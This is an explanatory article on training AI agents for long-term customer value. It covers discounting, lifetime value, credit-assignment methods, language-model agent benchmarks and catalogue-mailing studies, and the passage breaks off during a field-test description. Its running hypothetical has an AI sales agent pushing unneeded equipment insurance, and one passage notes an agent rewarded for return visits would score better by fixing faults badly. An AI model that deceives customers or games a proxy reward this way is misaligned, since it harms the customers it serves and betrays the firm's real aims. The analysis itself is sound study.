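# Training AI agents to favour long-term customer relationships over short-term reward

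## Short-term reward, later trust and the planning horizon

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Companies use this method, or similar ones, to recommend videos, choose who gets a catalogue and answer customers' chat messages. The score usually comes from something the company can count at once, such as a click, a sale or a thumbs-up. But much of what a company wants from its customers comes later, such as repeat orders, renewed subscriptions and trust in its advice. When actions that score well now harm these later outcomes, training on the immediate score can produce a system that earns well today while driving customers away. Machine learning researchers and marketing researchers have both worked on this problem, using nearly the same basic mathematics.

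A customer might write to a broadband company's AI sales agent about renewing a contract. The agent can push an add-on, such as insurance for equipment the customer doesn't own, or honestly advise that the basic plan is enough. Pushing the add-on brings in more money this month, but some customers will notice the charge later and be more likely to leave.

An *agent*, in the technical sense, is any system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. "Always push" and "always advise honestly" are simple policies, but a realistic one would depend on the customer's past purchases and messages. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, which here is the profit margin on the month's business with that customer.

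### Return, discounting and the horizon

If the company cares about more than this month, it needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The *return* does this. Write r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the reward one period later, and so on. The return is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

where γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three periods counts for 7.29 today.

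Setting γ = 0 removes every term after the first, so training credits an action only with its immediate reward. Researchers call this *short-sighted* or *myopic* training. The sales agent would get full credit for this month's margin even if the customer cancelled next month. *Farsighted* training uses a γ close to 1, so an action also gets credit or blame for what happens much later.

The usual rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent plans is the sum of the weights it gives to rewards over time. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), so a steady reward of 1 per period for ever is worth the same as a reward of 1/(1−γ) today. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, uses this quantity as the effective planning horizon. It is 1 period for γ = 0, 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

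The rule is rough, because with γ = 0.95 about 36% of the total weight still lies beyond period 20. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of periods needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the weight. For γ = 0.95, that is 59 periods if ε is 5% and 90 if ε is 1%.

A value of γ also means little without the length of a period. If a period is a month, a sales agent with γ = 0.95 looks ahead a year or two. If a period is one chat message, the same agent looks barely past the end of the conversation and gives almost no weight to the customer's decision to renew next spring.

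### Lifetime value as a value function

Marketing arrived at the same sum through accounting and calls it *customer lifetime value*, the discounted profit a firm expects from one customer over the whole relationship. Gupta and Zeithaml (2006), in *Customer Metrics and Their Impact on Financial Performance*, compare it with the discounted cash flow that finance departments calculate for any investment. They note two differences. Firms calculate customer lifetime value for individual customers or segments, and they account for the chance that a customer defects to a competitor.

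The simplest version needs three numbers. Suppose a customer brings in a constant margin m each period, with the first payment now, and stays from one period to the next with probability r, the *retention* rate. (Retention is a plain r; the rewards above carry a subscript.) The chance that the customer is still there after t periods is rᵗ, so the expected payment at that point is m·rᵗ and its weight today is γᵗ. Adding up gives

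V = m + m(γr) + m(γr)² + … = m/(1−γr)

Marketers usually work with a discount rate d, such as 10% a year, where machine learning researchers use γ. The online textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value* gives customer value as m(1+d)/(1+d−r), which matches the γ version of the formula when γ = 1/(1+d). At 80% retention and a 10% discount rate, a customer is worth about 3.67 times one period's margin. According to the chapter, the discount rate must also match the length of the period. A rate of 15% a year is about 7.2% per half-year, and confusing the two distorts every figure calculated from the rate.

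In reinforcement learning, a *value function* is an estimate of the return to expect from a given situation under a given policy. Customer lifetime value is exactly that. The situation is "this customer is still with us", the policy is whatever the firm does to its customers, and a customer who has gone is worth zero. One can see the match by writing the formula another way:

V = m + γrV

A customer's value today is today's margin plus that same value next period, discounted and multiplied by the probability that the customer stays. This recursive form makes value functions useful in training because an agent can learn from one period's margin and an estimate of the remaining value, without waiting for the relationship to end.

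### The add-on, worked through

For example, the sales agent might earn 10 a period by pushing the add-on and keep 70% of its customers from each period to the next, or earn 6 and keep 90% by giving honest advice. Which approach has the higher discounted return depends on the discount factor γ.

| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon, in periods | Value of always pushing | Value of always advising honestly |
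|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.833 | 6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.909 | 11 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 29.9 | 41.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 32.6 | 55.0 |

At γ = 0, the pushy policy earns 10 and the honest policy earns 6. Both earn 24 when γ is 0.833, which corresponds to a discount rate of 20% per period. At γ = 0.95, the honest policy earns 41.4 and the pushy one 29.9. If each period is a year, any firm that discounts the future at less than 20% a year should prefer the honest agent on commercial grounds alone.

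The value function can also be used to calculate the cost of a single lapse. Suppose the agent normally advises honestly and pushes the add-on just once, with γ = 0.95. The push brings in 4 immediately but lowers the chance of keeping the customer from 0.9 to 0.7. A customer who stays is worth 41.4 next period, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 × 41.4, or about 7.9, nearly twice the gain. The month's sales figures include the gain but not this loss, so the push looks like a success.

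Counting the first payment changes the result. Gupta and Zeithaml's simple formula is m·r/(1+d−r). Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* entry gives the same formula and states its assumption that the first margin arrives at the end of the first period. This formula's value is smaller than m/(1−γr) by exactly one payment of m. Omitting that payment is sensible when valuing existing customers whom the firm has already billed, but not when choosing what an agent should do now, because the immediate payment is the only reason to push. Without it, the value of γ at which pushing and honesty tie falls from 0.833 to about 0.635. A designer who used the formula for an agent without noticing the omission would make honesty look better than it is.

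The example also assumes that margin and retention never change and that lost customers never come back, which Marketing Dictionary lists among its assumptions. Retention in the example depends only on the agent's latest action, whereas real trust presumably builds up over many conversations and can collapse after one. A fuller model would include the level of trust in the situation the agent observes, but that introduces new problems.

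### Why a high discount factor is not enough

Setting γ to 0.99 is not enough to make an agent account for later trust, because γ only sets the weight of rewards that somebody records. A loss that never enters the reward gets no weight at any γ, and trust is hard to record. Gupta and Zeithaml class customers' perceptions and attitudes as unobservable metrics, which firms collect almost exclusively through surveys. Of these, firms measure satisfaction most. Companies measured trust far less, and Gupta and Zeithaml left it out of their review.

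So a designer falls back on a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that training optimizes in place of the one that matters. Repeat purchases are the natural choice because they appear in the company's books and are a *relationship outcome*, a late result of many interactions with the same person. But they are not the same as trust. Gupta and Zeithaml cite an old objection by Jacoby and Chestnut that repeat buying can reflect convenience or the cost of switching. Some of the damage may also show up in other people's spending. In *Measuring Customer Lifetime Value*, Singh and Jain (2013) criticize models of lifetime value for generally counting the customer's own spending and leaving out word of mouth. If the broadband customer warns three neighbours about the insurance, no record connects the resulting loss to the conversation that caused it.

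Even when the loss is on record, someone has to work out which earlier actions caused it. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and it applies to rewards as well as losses. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) describes it as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is hard in most real decision problems because the feedback is noisy and delayed and carries little or no information about causes, which makes good decisions difficult to tell from lucky outcomes. A broadband customer who cancels in month eight may have talked to the agent a dozen times, sat through two outages and received a rival's offer in the post. A high γ makes the cancellation count against all dozen conversations and doesn't pick out the one with the insurance, though some algorithms try to.

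Customer lifetime value varies so much that one customer's history is weak evidence of whether the agent behaved well. *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)* (Fader and Hardie, 2017) works through a subscription business that acquires 1,000 customers, each paying $100 at the start of every year, with a 10% discount rate. Under its fitted model, the average customer is worth about $362, with a standard deviation of roughly $325. About 37% of customers leave after the first year and are worth $100 each, while a customer who stayed for ever would be worth $1,100. Across all 1,000 customers the variation mostly averages out, and the total is about $362,000 with a standard deviation of about $10,300. Averages over large groups can therefore show whether a policy is better or worse, but not which conversation made the difference.

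Retention rates can rise even if no customer becomes more loyal, so they are an unreliable measure of trust. In the same example, the company kept 631 of its 1,000 customers into the second year, then 468, 382 and 326 in the years that followed. As a share of the previous year's customers, that is 63.1%, 74.2%, 81.6% and 85.3%. *Customer Lifetime Value* treats sorting as the standard explanation for this pattern, and it is simpler than growing loyalty. The customers most prone to leave go first, and those who remain were more loyal all along. A team that introduced a new sales agent in year two could easily credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Marketing makes the agent's effect even harder to isolate, since firms aim offers at particular customers and retention is partly a response to those offers. The clean way to separate the agent's effect from everything else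 is to assign customers to different policies at random and compare their retention over time.

Waiting costs money, however, and companies update their agents long before most relationships have ended. This can lead them to underestimate what customers are worth. In Fader and Hardie's data, the average customer is worth $247 over the five years observed and $362 once projected renewals are included, so the five-year count misses almost a third of the value. In the add-on example, such an underestimate changes the decision. Suppose the team retrains the agent after three monthly periods and compares total undiscounted margin per customer so far. Pushing has brought in 21.9 and honesty 16.3, and honesty only takes the lead in the seventh month. Retention already favours honesty by month three, since about 73% of the honestly advised customers would stay for a fourth month against 34% of the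 others, but the team has to know to check it.

Firms often can't tell when a customer has left. A broadband company sees cancellations, but a grocery shop or mail-order firm doesn't know whether someone who hasn't bought for six months has left or just needs nothing. Singh and Jain treat this as the central difficulty of measuring lifetime value where there is no contract. Some firms deal with it by forecasting each customer's spending over a fixed window of a few years. These forecasts are most accurate for the next period, and their errors grow as the window lengthens.

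Errors of this kind matter more as γ rises. An agent with γ = 0 needs no estimate of retention, but at γ = 0.95 its choice depends on one. If the team has watched only 100 customers under each policy for one period, an error of five percentage points in a retention rate would not be unusual. If it overestimates retention under pushing at 75% and underestimates retention under honesty at 85%, the computed values become 34.8 for pushing and 31.2 for honesty, and the farsighted agent pushes the add-on. The most common formula in subscription software divides margin by the rate at which customers leave, which is the extreme case of γ = 1. As the textbook chapter points out, a fall in monthly departures from 2% to 1% doubles the customer's apparent value under this formula.

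For this reason a shorter horizon can give better results when data are scarce. *POMRL* separates the γ used to judge the outcome from the γ an agent uses for planning. With few samples, the best planning γ balances the harm of ignoring the distant future against the harm of trusting a poor estimate of it. As data accumulate, the best planning horizon grows. The argument is reasonable, but if the sales agent's γ is lowered to 0.8 for steadier estimates, pushing wins by 22.7 to 21.4 even when every retention figure is correct. A team in that position probably does better to get more data than to shorten the horizon.

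A moderately long horizon can also be worse than none. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one of two branches gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5. The agent takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and avoids it at very low and very high ones. The sales equivalent would be a deal that brings in revenue next month and triggers a full refund the month after. An agent that looks one step further ahead counts the revenue but may still give the refund too little weight.

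### Profit, return visits and welfare

All of this assumes that the company knows which later outcome it wants. "Good for the relationship" can refer to the firm's long-term profit, the user's return visits or the user's welfare, and discussions of long-term training tend to conflate the three.

Customer lifetime value measures profit, so the customer's interests enter the formula only through the retention rate r, to the extent that people who get bad advice notice and leave. In the add-on example they do, and honest advice earns more in the long run. Suppose instead that the company ties customers into long contracts, or that the charge is so small that few notice it, and retention under pushing rises from 70% to 80%. At γ = 0.95, pushing is then worth 41.7, just above the 41.4 for honest advice. If both policies keep 90% of customers, pushing is worth more at every γ, and by a wider margin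 the further ahead the agent looks, even though the customer still has insurance for equipment that doesn't exist. Farsighted training on profit favours honesty only as far as customers can detect dishonesty and act on it, which depends on the market and not on the training method.

Return visits can be a misleading measure of what users want, even though nobody forces a person to open an app. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) explains why, using a model of a platform that wants to maximize its users' utility but sees only their behaviour, while the users' choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. Such users can have long sessions and get very little out of them. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, but others raise engagement while making users less happy. In the model, a series of changes can also steadily increase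 engagement until users abruptly quit altogether. A company that relied on return visits as its early warning would see no sign of trouble before they quit.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) reaches a starker result, also in a mathematical model, where the available content changes depending on how the platform recommends it. If all users are alike, optimizing for engagement never gives them higher welfare than recommending at random, and under some conditions it gives them less. With two types of user, either method can give higher welfare. These are theorems about simplified platforms, so they show that the gap between engagement and welfare can be large, but not how large it is on any real service.

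Some customers also leave because the service has met their need. Singh and Jain give the example of childcare, where every customer leaves within a few years, whatever the firm does, because children grow up. A broadband customer has no reason to return to the chat window if the agent fixes the fault properly the first time, so an agent rewarded for return visits would score better by fixing it badly.

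## Experiments on passing a late reward back to an early action

Researchers can reproduce the broadband company's problem on a small scale, with a task in which an early action is rewarded only after a long stretch of unrelated activity. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sets such a task in a simple 3D video game. Several later papers reuse this version.

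### The key and the door

The agent starts in a small two-room maze that contains a key. It has five seconds to find and touch the key, and it earns nothing for doing so. The game then moves it to an open square, where it spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points. Finally it arrives in a corridor with a locked door. It can open the door and collect the 10 points behind it only if it has the key.

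*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same work, gives the settings. The agent acts 15 times a second, so the 30-second apple phase lasts 450 steps. Each of 120 squares holds an apple with probability 0.3, and an apple is worth 5 points. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, 18 times the reward for opening the door. Because the number of apples varies by chance, the apple score has a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. An episode with the key and few apples can easily score lower than one with no key and many apples.

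These settings let us calculate how hard the key's effect is to detect. Suppose someone compares the average return of episodes with and without the key, and wants the difference to be twice its standard error. If the randomness of the apples is spread evenly over the 450 steps, the numbers are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Door reward, valued at the key | Standard deviation of apple reward | Episodes needed of each kind |
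|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25.1 | 50 |
| 0.998 | 4.1 | 17.1 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 8.4 | 48,000 |
| 0.96 | 0.0000001 | 4.2 | about 10¹⁶ |

Discounting reduces the noise, but it reduces the door's reward much faster. Even the first row is optimistic, because an untrained agent touches the key only by accident. If that happens in one episode out of 20, the comparison takes about 530 episodes in total. The comparison also assumes that someone already suspects that the key matters, whereas a learning algorithm has to work out which of the 75 steps in the first phase mattered, with no hint.

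The difficulty comes mainly from random variation in the apple reward, and less from its size. When Hung and colleagues fixed the number of apples at 36, keeping the average reward the same, learning suffered much less than when the number varied. In another test, they raised the variance from 25 to 361 while holding the average constant. An agent with an ordinary memory network and no discounting learned to fetch the key at low variance but did worse as the variance rose. For a firm, the equivalent of the apples is all the revenue that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the agent's advice.

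### Whole-episode returns and temporal differences

The most direct remedy for short-sightedness is to credit each action with all the reward that follows it in the episode (the γ = 1 row of the table). This estimate is right on average but noisy. Most algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a *baseline*, a prediction of the return, which removes the predictable part of the apple score but leaves the random part. Averaging over more episodes also helps, but the number needed grows in proportion to the variance.

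Hung and colleagues describe discounting as another way to reduce noise, but one that introduces a systematic error. With little data, the reduction in noise can outweigh that error, as *POMRL* found for planning horizons. *POMRL* builds on a 2015 paper by Nan Jiang and colleagues, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. In the 2015 paper's bound on the loss, the part due to estimation error grows with 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A long horizon carries a risk similar to overfitting, because it lets more policies look like the best one, so chance errors in the data are more likely to make a wrong policy look best.

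Hung and colleagues saw something similar in an easier game, where the agent only has to remember a coloured square it has seen. Agents with high discount factors did worse than agents with γ = 0.96, because the longer horizon added noise and wasn't needed for the task. In the key task, though, a horizon short enough to reduce the noise from the apples also excludes the reward for opening the door.

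*Temporal-difference learning* reduces the noise in a different way. After each step, it moves the value estimate for the situation the agent has just left towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the new situation:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

Here α is a small step size. Each update depends on the randomness of one step instead of 450, but the door's reward is slow to affect the values of earlier situations. In the simplest version, which keeps a table of values, the first successful episode raises only the value of the last situation before the reward, and the next episode raises the value of the one before that. Even if every episode followed the same path, the door's reward would take at least 450 episodes to affect the value of the key. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct errors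 in these values can grow exponentially with the delay.

*Eligibility traces* speed this up by keeping a fading record of the situations the agent has passed through. When a reward arrives, every situation on the record gets a share, which is multiplied by γλ for each step back in time. A λ of 0 gives the one-step rule, and a λ of 1 gives the whole-episode return. At λ = 0.9, a common choice, the key's direct share of the door reward is 0.9⁴⁵⁰, less than 10⁻²⁰ even without discounting. The last apple before the door gets far more credit for the 10 points than the key does. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticises the method for using time as its only measure of relevance.

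The key task also hides information from the agent, whose view in the apple square is the same whether or not it holds the key. A value estimate based only on this view averages over both cases, so it passes back no information about the key. The same problem arises if customer records look identical for a satisfied customer and one who has just noticed the insurance charge.

### Moving the reward to the key

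Three methods from 2018 and 2019 try to connect the door and the key directly, without going through every step in between.

RUDDER changes the rewards. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, learns from finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. Leaving the apples aside, suppose the network predicts 2 at the start, because the agent usually misses the key. The prediction jumps to 9 when the agent touches the key and reaches 10 when the door opens. The agent then receives 7 immediately for touching the key and 1 for opening the door, and the remaining 2 is assigned to the starting position. A correction at the end makes the total match the real return. Since every episode keeps its total, Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policy stays the same. With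 perfect predictions, the expected future reward after any action is zero, so even an agent with γ = 0 could learn to fetch the key.

*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* reports tests of the method on three small artificial tasks, with 100 runs of each. One is structured like the add-on problem. The right opening moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at step 20, while any other opening earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and its lead grew with the delay. The results were weaker on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER ended with the higher score in 29 and a standard algorithm in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The clear gains came in four games that the paper singles out for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*, where the score arrives long after the throw. According to the paper, the predicting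 network also takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

Researchers later looked for ways to divide up the return with less computation. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share, and another that fits the return from random samples of steps, trading some accuracy for simplicity.

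In *Temporal Value Transport*, the method of Hung and colleagues, the agent stores in memory a compressed record of what it sees at each step. When it reaches the door, it retrieves stored records to help predict whether a reward is coming, and the record of the key is useful for this. If a retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm adds a share of the value predicted at the door to the reward at the remembered moment. The agent's ordinary discount factor can then stay low. In these experiments it was 0.96, which gives a horizon of 25 steps, or less than two seconds.

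Only the agent with this mechanism learned to pick up the key reliably. In the key phase, the return it learned from had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. The method also worked in a variant where every outcome was a penalty. One key led to a penalty of 1, another to a penalty of 10, and picking up neither led to a penalty of 20. Customer retention is closer to this variant, because much of the benefit of early care comes from preventing later losses.

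The method has drawbacks. The transported value is a reward the environment never gave, so it changes an episode's total reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same. When a task didn't need long-term credit, stray retrievals could bias the agent, and on one such test it did slightly worse than the same agent without the mechanism. The agent must also find the key by chance before it can learn anything about it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires a long series of lucky moves before the first reward, the mechanism never switched on.

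Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. The method compares two probabilities:

h(action | situation, outcome) / π(action | situation)

The ratio divides the probability that the agent took the action, given the outcome, by the policy's ordinary probability of taking it. If an untrained agent touches the key in 10% of all episodes, but in every episode where the door opens, the ratio is 10. If it circles the apples clockwise in half of all episodes and also in half of the successful ones, the ratio is 1. The credit formula subtracts 1 from the ratio and multiplies the result by the discounted reward, so circling gets no credit for the door, and touching the key likewise gets none for the apples. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the factor by which the action raises the chance of the outcome.

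Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that ordinary value functions can be rewritten exactly in this form, and that the method works on small tasks designed to make older methods fail. However, the probability in the numerator is hard to estimate. Two years later, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still treated learning it efficiently from limited data as an open question. This is the main obstacle for a firm with few cancellations to learn from.

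### Remembering is not crediting

Temporal Value Transport relies on memory, which might suggest that a good enough memory would solve the problem by itself. To test this, *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines memory and credit assignment separately. The memory a task requires is the number of past steps an agent must take into account to act or predict well. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps over which the best action earns more total reward than every alternative.

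The broadband example illustrates the second definition, credit assignment length. At γ = 0.95, pushing the add-on once earns 4 immediately, and the expected losses from departing customers don't exceed that until the sixth period. The credit assignment length is therefore six periods, however well the agent remembers the conversation. In the key task, it is the whole episode, yet the agent needs hardly any memory to act well because walking to the door is right in any case.

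Many earlier tests required both memory and credit assignment, so Ni and colleagues built mazes that test them separately. They compared recurrent networks with Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they were no better than recurrent networks at long-term credit assignment. They also needed a lot of data even on some tasks with short delays. A sales agent with a complete customer history could therefore recall a complaint from March without learning that its own advice in February caused it.

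### Language-model agents in 2026

Language-model agents often receive only one reward during training, at the end of the task. WebShop, a common benchmark, is a simulated online shop where the agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a request. One request is for a machine-washable tuxedo shirt in heather grey, youth fit, size medium, for under $30. In ALFWorld, another benchmark, the agent has up to 50 steps to complete each text-based household chore.

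Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts at buying the shirt succeed. Every action in the successful attempts gets a credit of roughly +1.7, and every action in the failures gets about −0.6. If the model finds the right shirt, fit and colour but then chooses the wrong size, every step in that attempt gets −0.6, including the good ones.

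*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gets worse as episodes lengthen. GRPO subtracts the same baseline at every step, namely the success rate from the start of the task, although the real chance of success changes along the way. In the shirt example, the baseline is 25%. If a bad search lowers the chance of success to 2%, the average squared learning signal at that point is about 0.07, against 0.02 with no baseline, so the baseline more than triples the noise it is meant to remove. In the paper's experiments with a search task, the mismatch between the baseline and the real chance of success grew with the number of turns.

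Some methods compare different continuations from the same state. VinePPO returns to an intermediate state, samples several new continuations, and uses their average result as the state's value. This needs no learned value function, but it requires many extra steps. Sampling four continuations after each step of a 15-step episode could add 420 steps. GiGPO avoids most of these extra steps by looking for states that existing attempts share. If two attempts reach the same product page and one clicks "youth" while the other clicks "men", GiGPO compares how the attempts ended. But shared states can be rare, and a few lucky endings can make a poor action look good.

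A second approach is to train a better *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each point. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, first checked how well an ordinary critic ranks alternative actions. They sampled several actions from the same point, played each one out repeatedly, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. Far from the end of the episode, the critic did little better than chance. Their method, SCALE, adds a separate prediction of the probability that the task will succeed. An action that raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a credit of 0.3, which is essentially RUDDER's redistribution applied to success. SCALE gives this credit less weight when recent predictions have been poor. It raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the best competing method, with training time close to GRPO's.

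The third approach revives hindsight credit assignment. After an episode ends, HCAPO and *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) add the final outcome to the model's prompt and calculate the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. HCAPO compares this hindsight probability with the average for the episode. *RELACE* also divides it by the action's original probability, as the 2019 formula requires, because an action may be probable in hindsight only because it was already probable beforehand. It uses the result to adjust the return and then makes GiGPO's comparison between shared states. The scoring generates no new text and took about 7 of the 86 seconds in each round of training.

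The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that two of these papers report for Qwen2.5, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, Chakrabarti and Indurthi | WebShop, Chakrabarti and Indurthi | ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues | WebShop, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | – | – |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 86.1 | 65.0 |
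| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 | – | – |
| SCALE | – | – | 93.4 | 78.1 |

In both papers, crediting individual steps beats plain GRPO in most comparisons, though HCAPO falls below it on WebShop. The ranking among the newer methods is much less certain. The two papers' WebShop scores for GRPO differ by almost 15 points, while RELACE leads GiGPO on WebShop by less than 6. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took their baseline scores from earlier papers, and their method uses a discount factor of 0.6 where GiGPO uses 0.95, so hindsight scoring may not explain the whole difference. Training on the benchmark also matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that was prompted without this training, completed 25.3% of the WebShop tasks. Some of what the small models learn may apply only to this one simulated shop.

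RELACE also limits each hindsight weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, so hindsight can change an action's return by at most a fifth. The weight multiplies the final reward, which is zero in a failed task, so hindsight can't show which step caused the failure. Only the comparison with other attempts can do that. This limitation is serious for a firm that wants to know which conversation lost it a customer. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the scores as a measure of relevance in retrospect and do not claim that the scores identify causes.

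### From finished episodes to customers

All these experiments have a clear end. RUDDER learns from completed episodes, and hindsight scoring needs a final outcome to put into the prompt. A broadband contract, however, may run for years, well past the agent's next retraining. Success in the experiments is also unambiguous, since the door either opens or stays shut, and WebShop can check the shirt's size and colour against the request. A renewed contract is harder to interpret, because the customer may trust the company or may only find switching inconvenient.

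The games also contain no one who changes in response to the agent. Picking up the key has no effect on the apples, and Hung and colleagues rely on this independence when they calculate how much noise the apples add. But a customer who has bought useless insurance may read the next message with suspicion, call more often or stop asking for advice. The revenue that arrives in the meantime then partly results from the early action, and an algorithm that filters it out as noise would discard some of the evidence of that action's effect. The same honest offer can also have a different effect on the second visit than on the first, so its average past effect is a poor predictor of its next one.

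Methods that compare attempts are also harder to use with real customers. GRPO and its successors need several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and VinePPO needs to restart from the middle of an attempt. Designers of simulated businesses can arrange this by training from archived business states. With real customers, a company can only compare people who seem alike, and unobserved differences between them add noise.

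## Catalogue mailings: choosing actions by a customer's lifetime value

Mail-order firms had to judge the delayed effects of their actions on real customers long before chat agents existed. A catalogue firm mails a new issue every few weeks and pays for every copy, and an issue sent in January may contribute to an order in March. Firms usually estimated each customer's chance of ordering from the next catalogue and mailed it to everyone whose expected order would cover the cost.

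Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, argued that this rule is short-sighted. A catalogue can make a later order more likely, so mailing someone who probably won't buy now may be profitable. The rule also overstates the newest catalogue's effect. Sun's doctoral thesis on the same project, *Constructing Learning Models from Data* (2003), points out that the rule treats the chance of an order without the new catalogue as zero, although a customer who is ready to buy will often order from an old issue.

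Simester and colleagues instead treated mailing as a sequence of decisions and defined the return as profit over the whole customer relationship. The reward in each mailing period was the profit on a customer's orders minus the cost of any catalogue sent. They counted each order in the period when it arrived, whichever catalogue had prompted it. The firm couldn't link about 15% of purchases to a particular catalogue anyway.

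### From order histories to customer states

The data came from a firm that sold women's clothing at moderate to high prices. They covered about 1.73 million customers and 133 catalogues over six years, and included a record of who had received each catalogue. Many catalogue firms didn't keep such records because they didn't use them.

Thirteen variables described each customer at each mailing date. They included the time since the last order, the number and average size of past orders, the season, and a "mailing stock", which counts the catalogues a customer has received and gives older ones less weight. With a weekly decay factor of 0.9, a catalogue from three weeks ago counts for 0.73.

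No two customers match on all 13 variables, so Simester and colleagues grouped similar ones into *states*. They grouped customers by long-run profit rather than by the chance of ordering next time, because a new customer and an established one can have the same chance now but very different prospects. They first fitted a rough prediction of each customer's discounted future profit under the firm's existing policy. Then they repeatedly took the group in which this prediction varied most and split it in two, along a line chosen to separate high predictions from low ones. They stopped at 500 states for active customers, who had bought within three years, and another 500 for inactive ones.

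For each active state they looked up what had happened after the firm mailed a customer and after it did not. The average profit gave the expected reward, and the share of customers who moved to each other state gave the transition probabilities. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where s is the customer's state, a is "mail" or "don't mail", and V(s′) is the value of the state that follows. An algorithm called *policy iteration* starts from the firm's old policy and calculates V for every state. It then switches each state to whichever action has the higher Q, recalculates V, and repeats until nothing changes.

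In an invented example, a customer who hasn't bought for 18 months is worth $30, and a recent buyer is worth $90. Mailing a catalogue lowers this period's expected profit by 40 cents, but it raises the chance that the customer becomes a recent buyer from 1% to 2%. With γ at 0.98 per period, that extra percentage point is worth 0.98 × 0.01 × the $60 difference in value, or about 59 cents. This is more than the 40 cents lost, so the new rule would send the catalogue even though the old rule would not.

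The amount of mailing depended heavily on the discount rate. The firm's existing policy mailed 59% of active customers on average. The table gives the estimated value per customer, checked against customers whose data was not used to design the policy.

| Monthly interest rate | Value, existing policy | Value, new policy | Gain | Share mailed, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11.14 | $11.88 | 7% | 21% |
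| 10% | $17.58 | $18.82 | 7% | 43% |
| 5% | $35.13 | $40.40 | 15% | 64% |
| 3% | $55.25 | $71.16 | 29% | 73% |
| 0.87% | $140.45 | $248.81 | 77% | 76% |

The check on fresh customers mattered because the algorithm tends to pick actions that looked good by luck. When Simester and colleagues used data from only 100,000 customers, the estimate at a 3% rate fell from $78.31 to $67.76 on fresh data. With 1.63 million customers, it fell from $74.14 to $71.16.

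Fresh data of the same kind can't correct for information that the firm used and the model lacks. Suppose the firm knows which lapsed customers still buy clothes from its rivals, and mails only those. In the model's data, lapsed customers who got a catalogue were profitable, so the model recommends mailing all of them. Sun reports this error in an early version of the model, which recommended mailing almost every inactive customer because the firm had been choosing among them with outside data that the model didn't have. The researchers then left inactive customers to the firm's own policy.

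### The field test

The test ran for six months in 2003 and covered 12 catalogues and 60,000 customers who had bought within the previous three years. Simester and colleagues split the customers into three groups of about 20,000 by estimated value, with boundaries at $24 and $71. Within each group, they randomly assigned customers to either the new policy or the firm's usual one.

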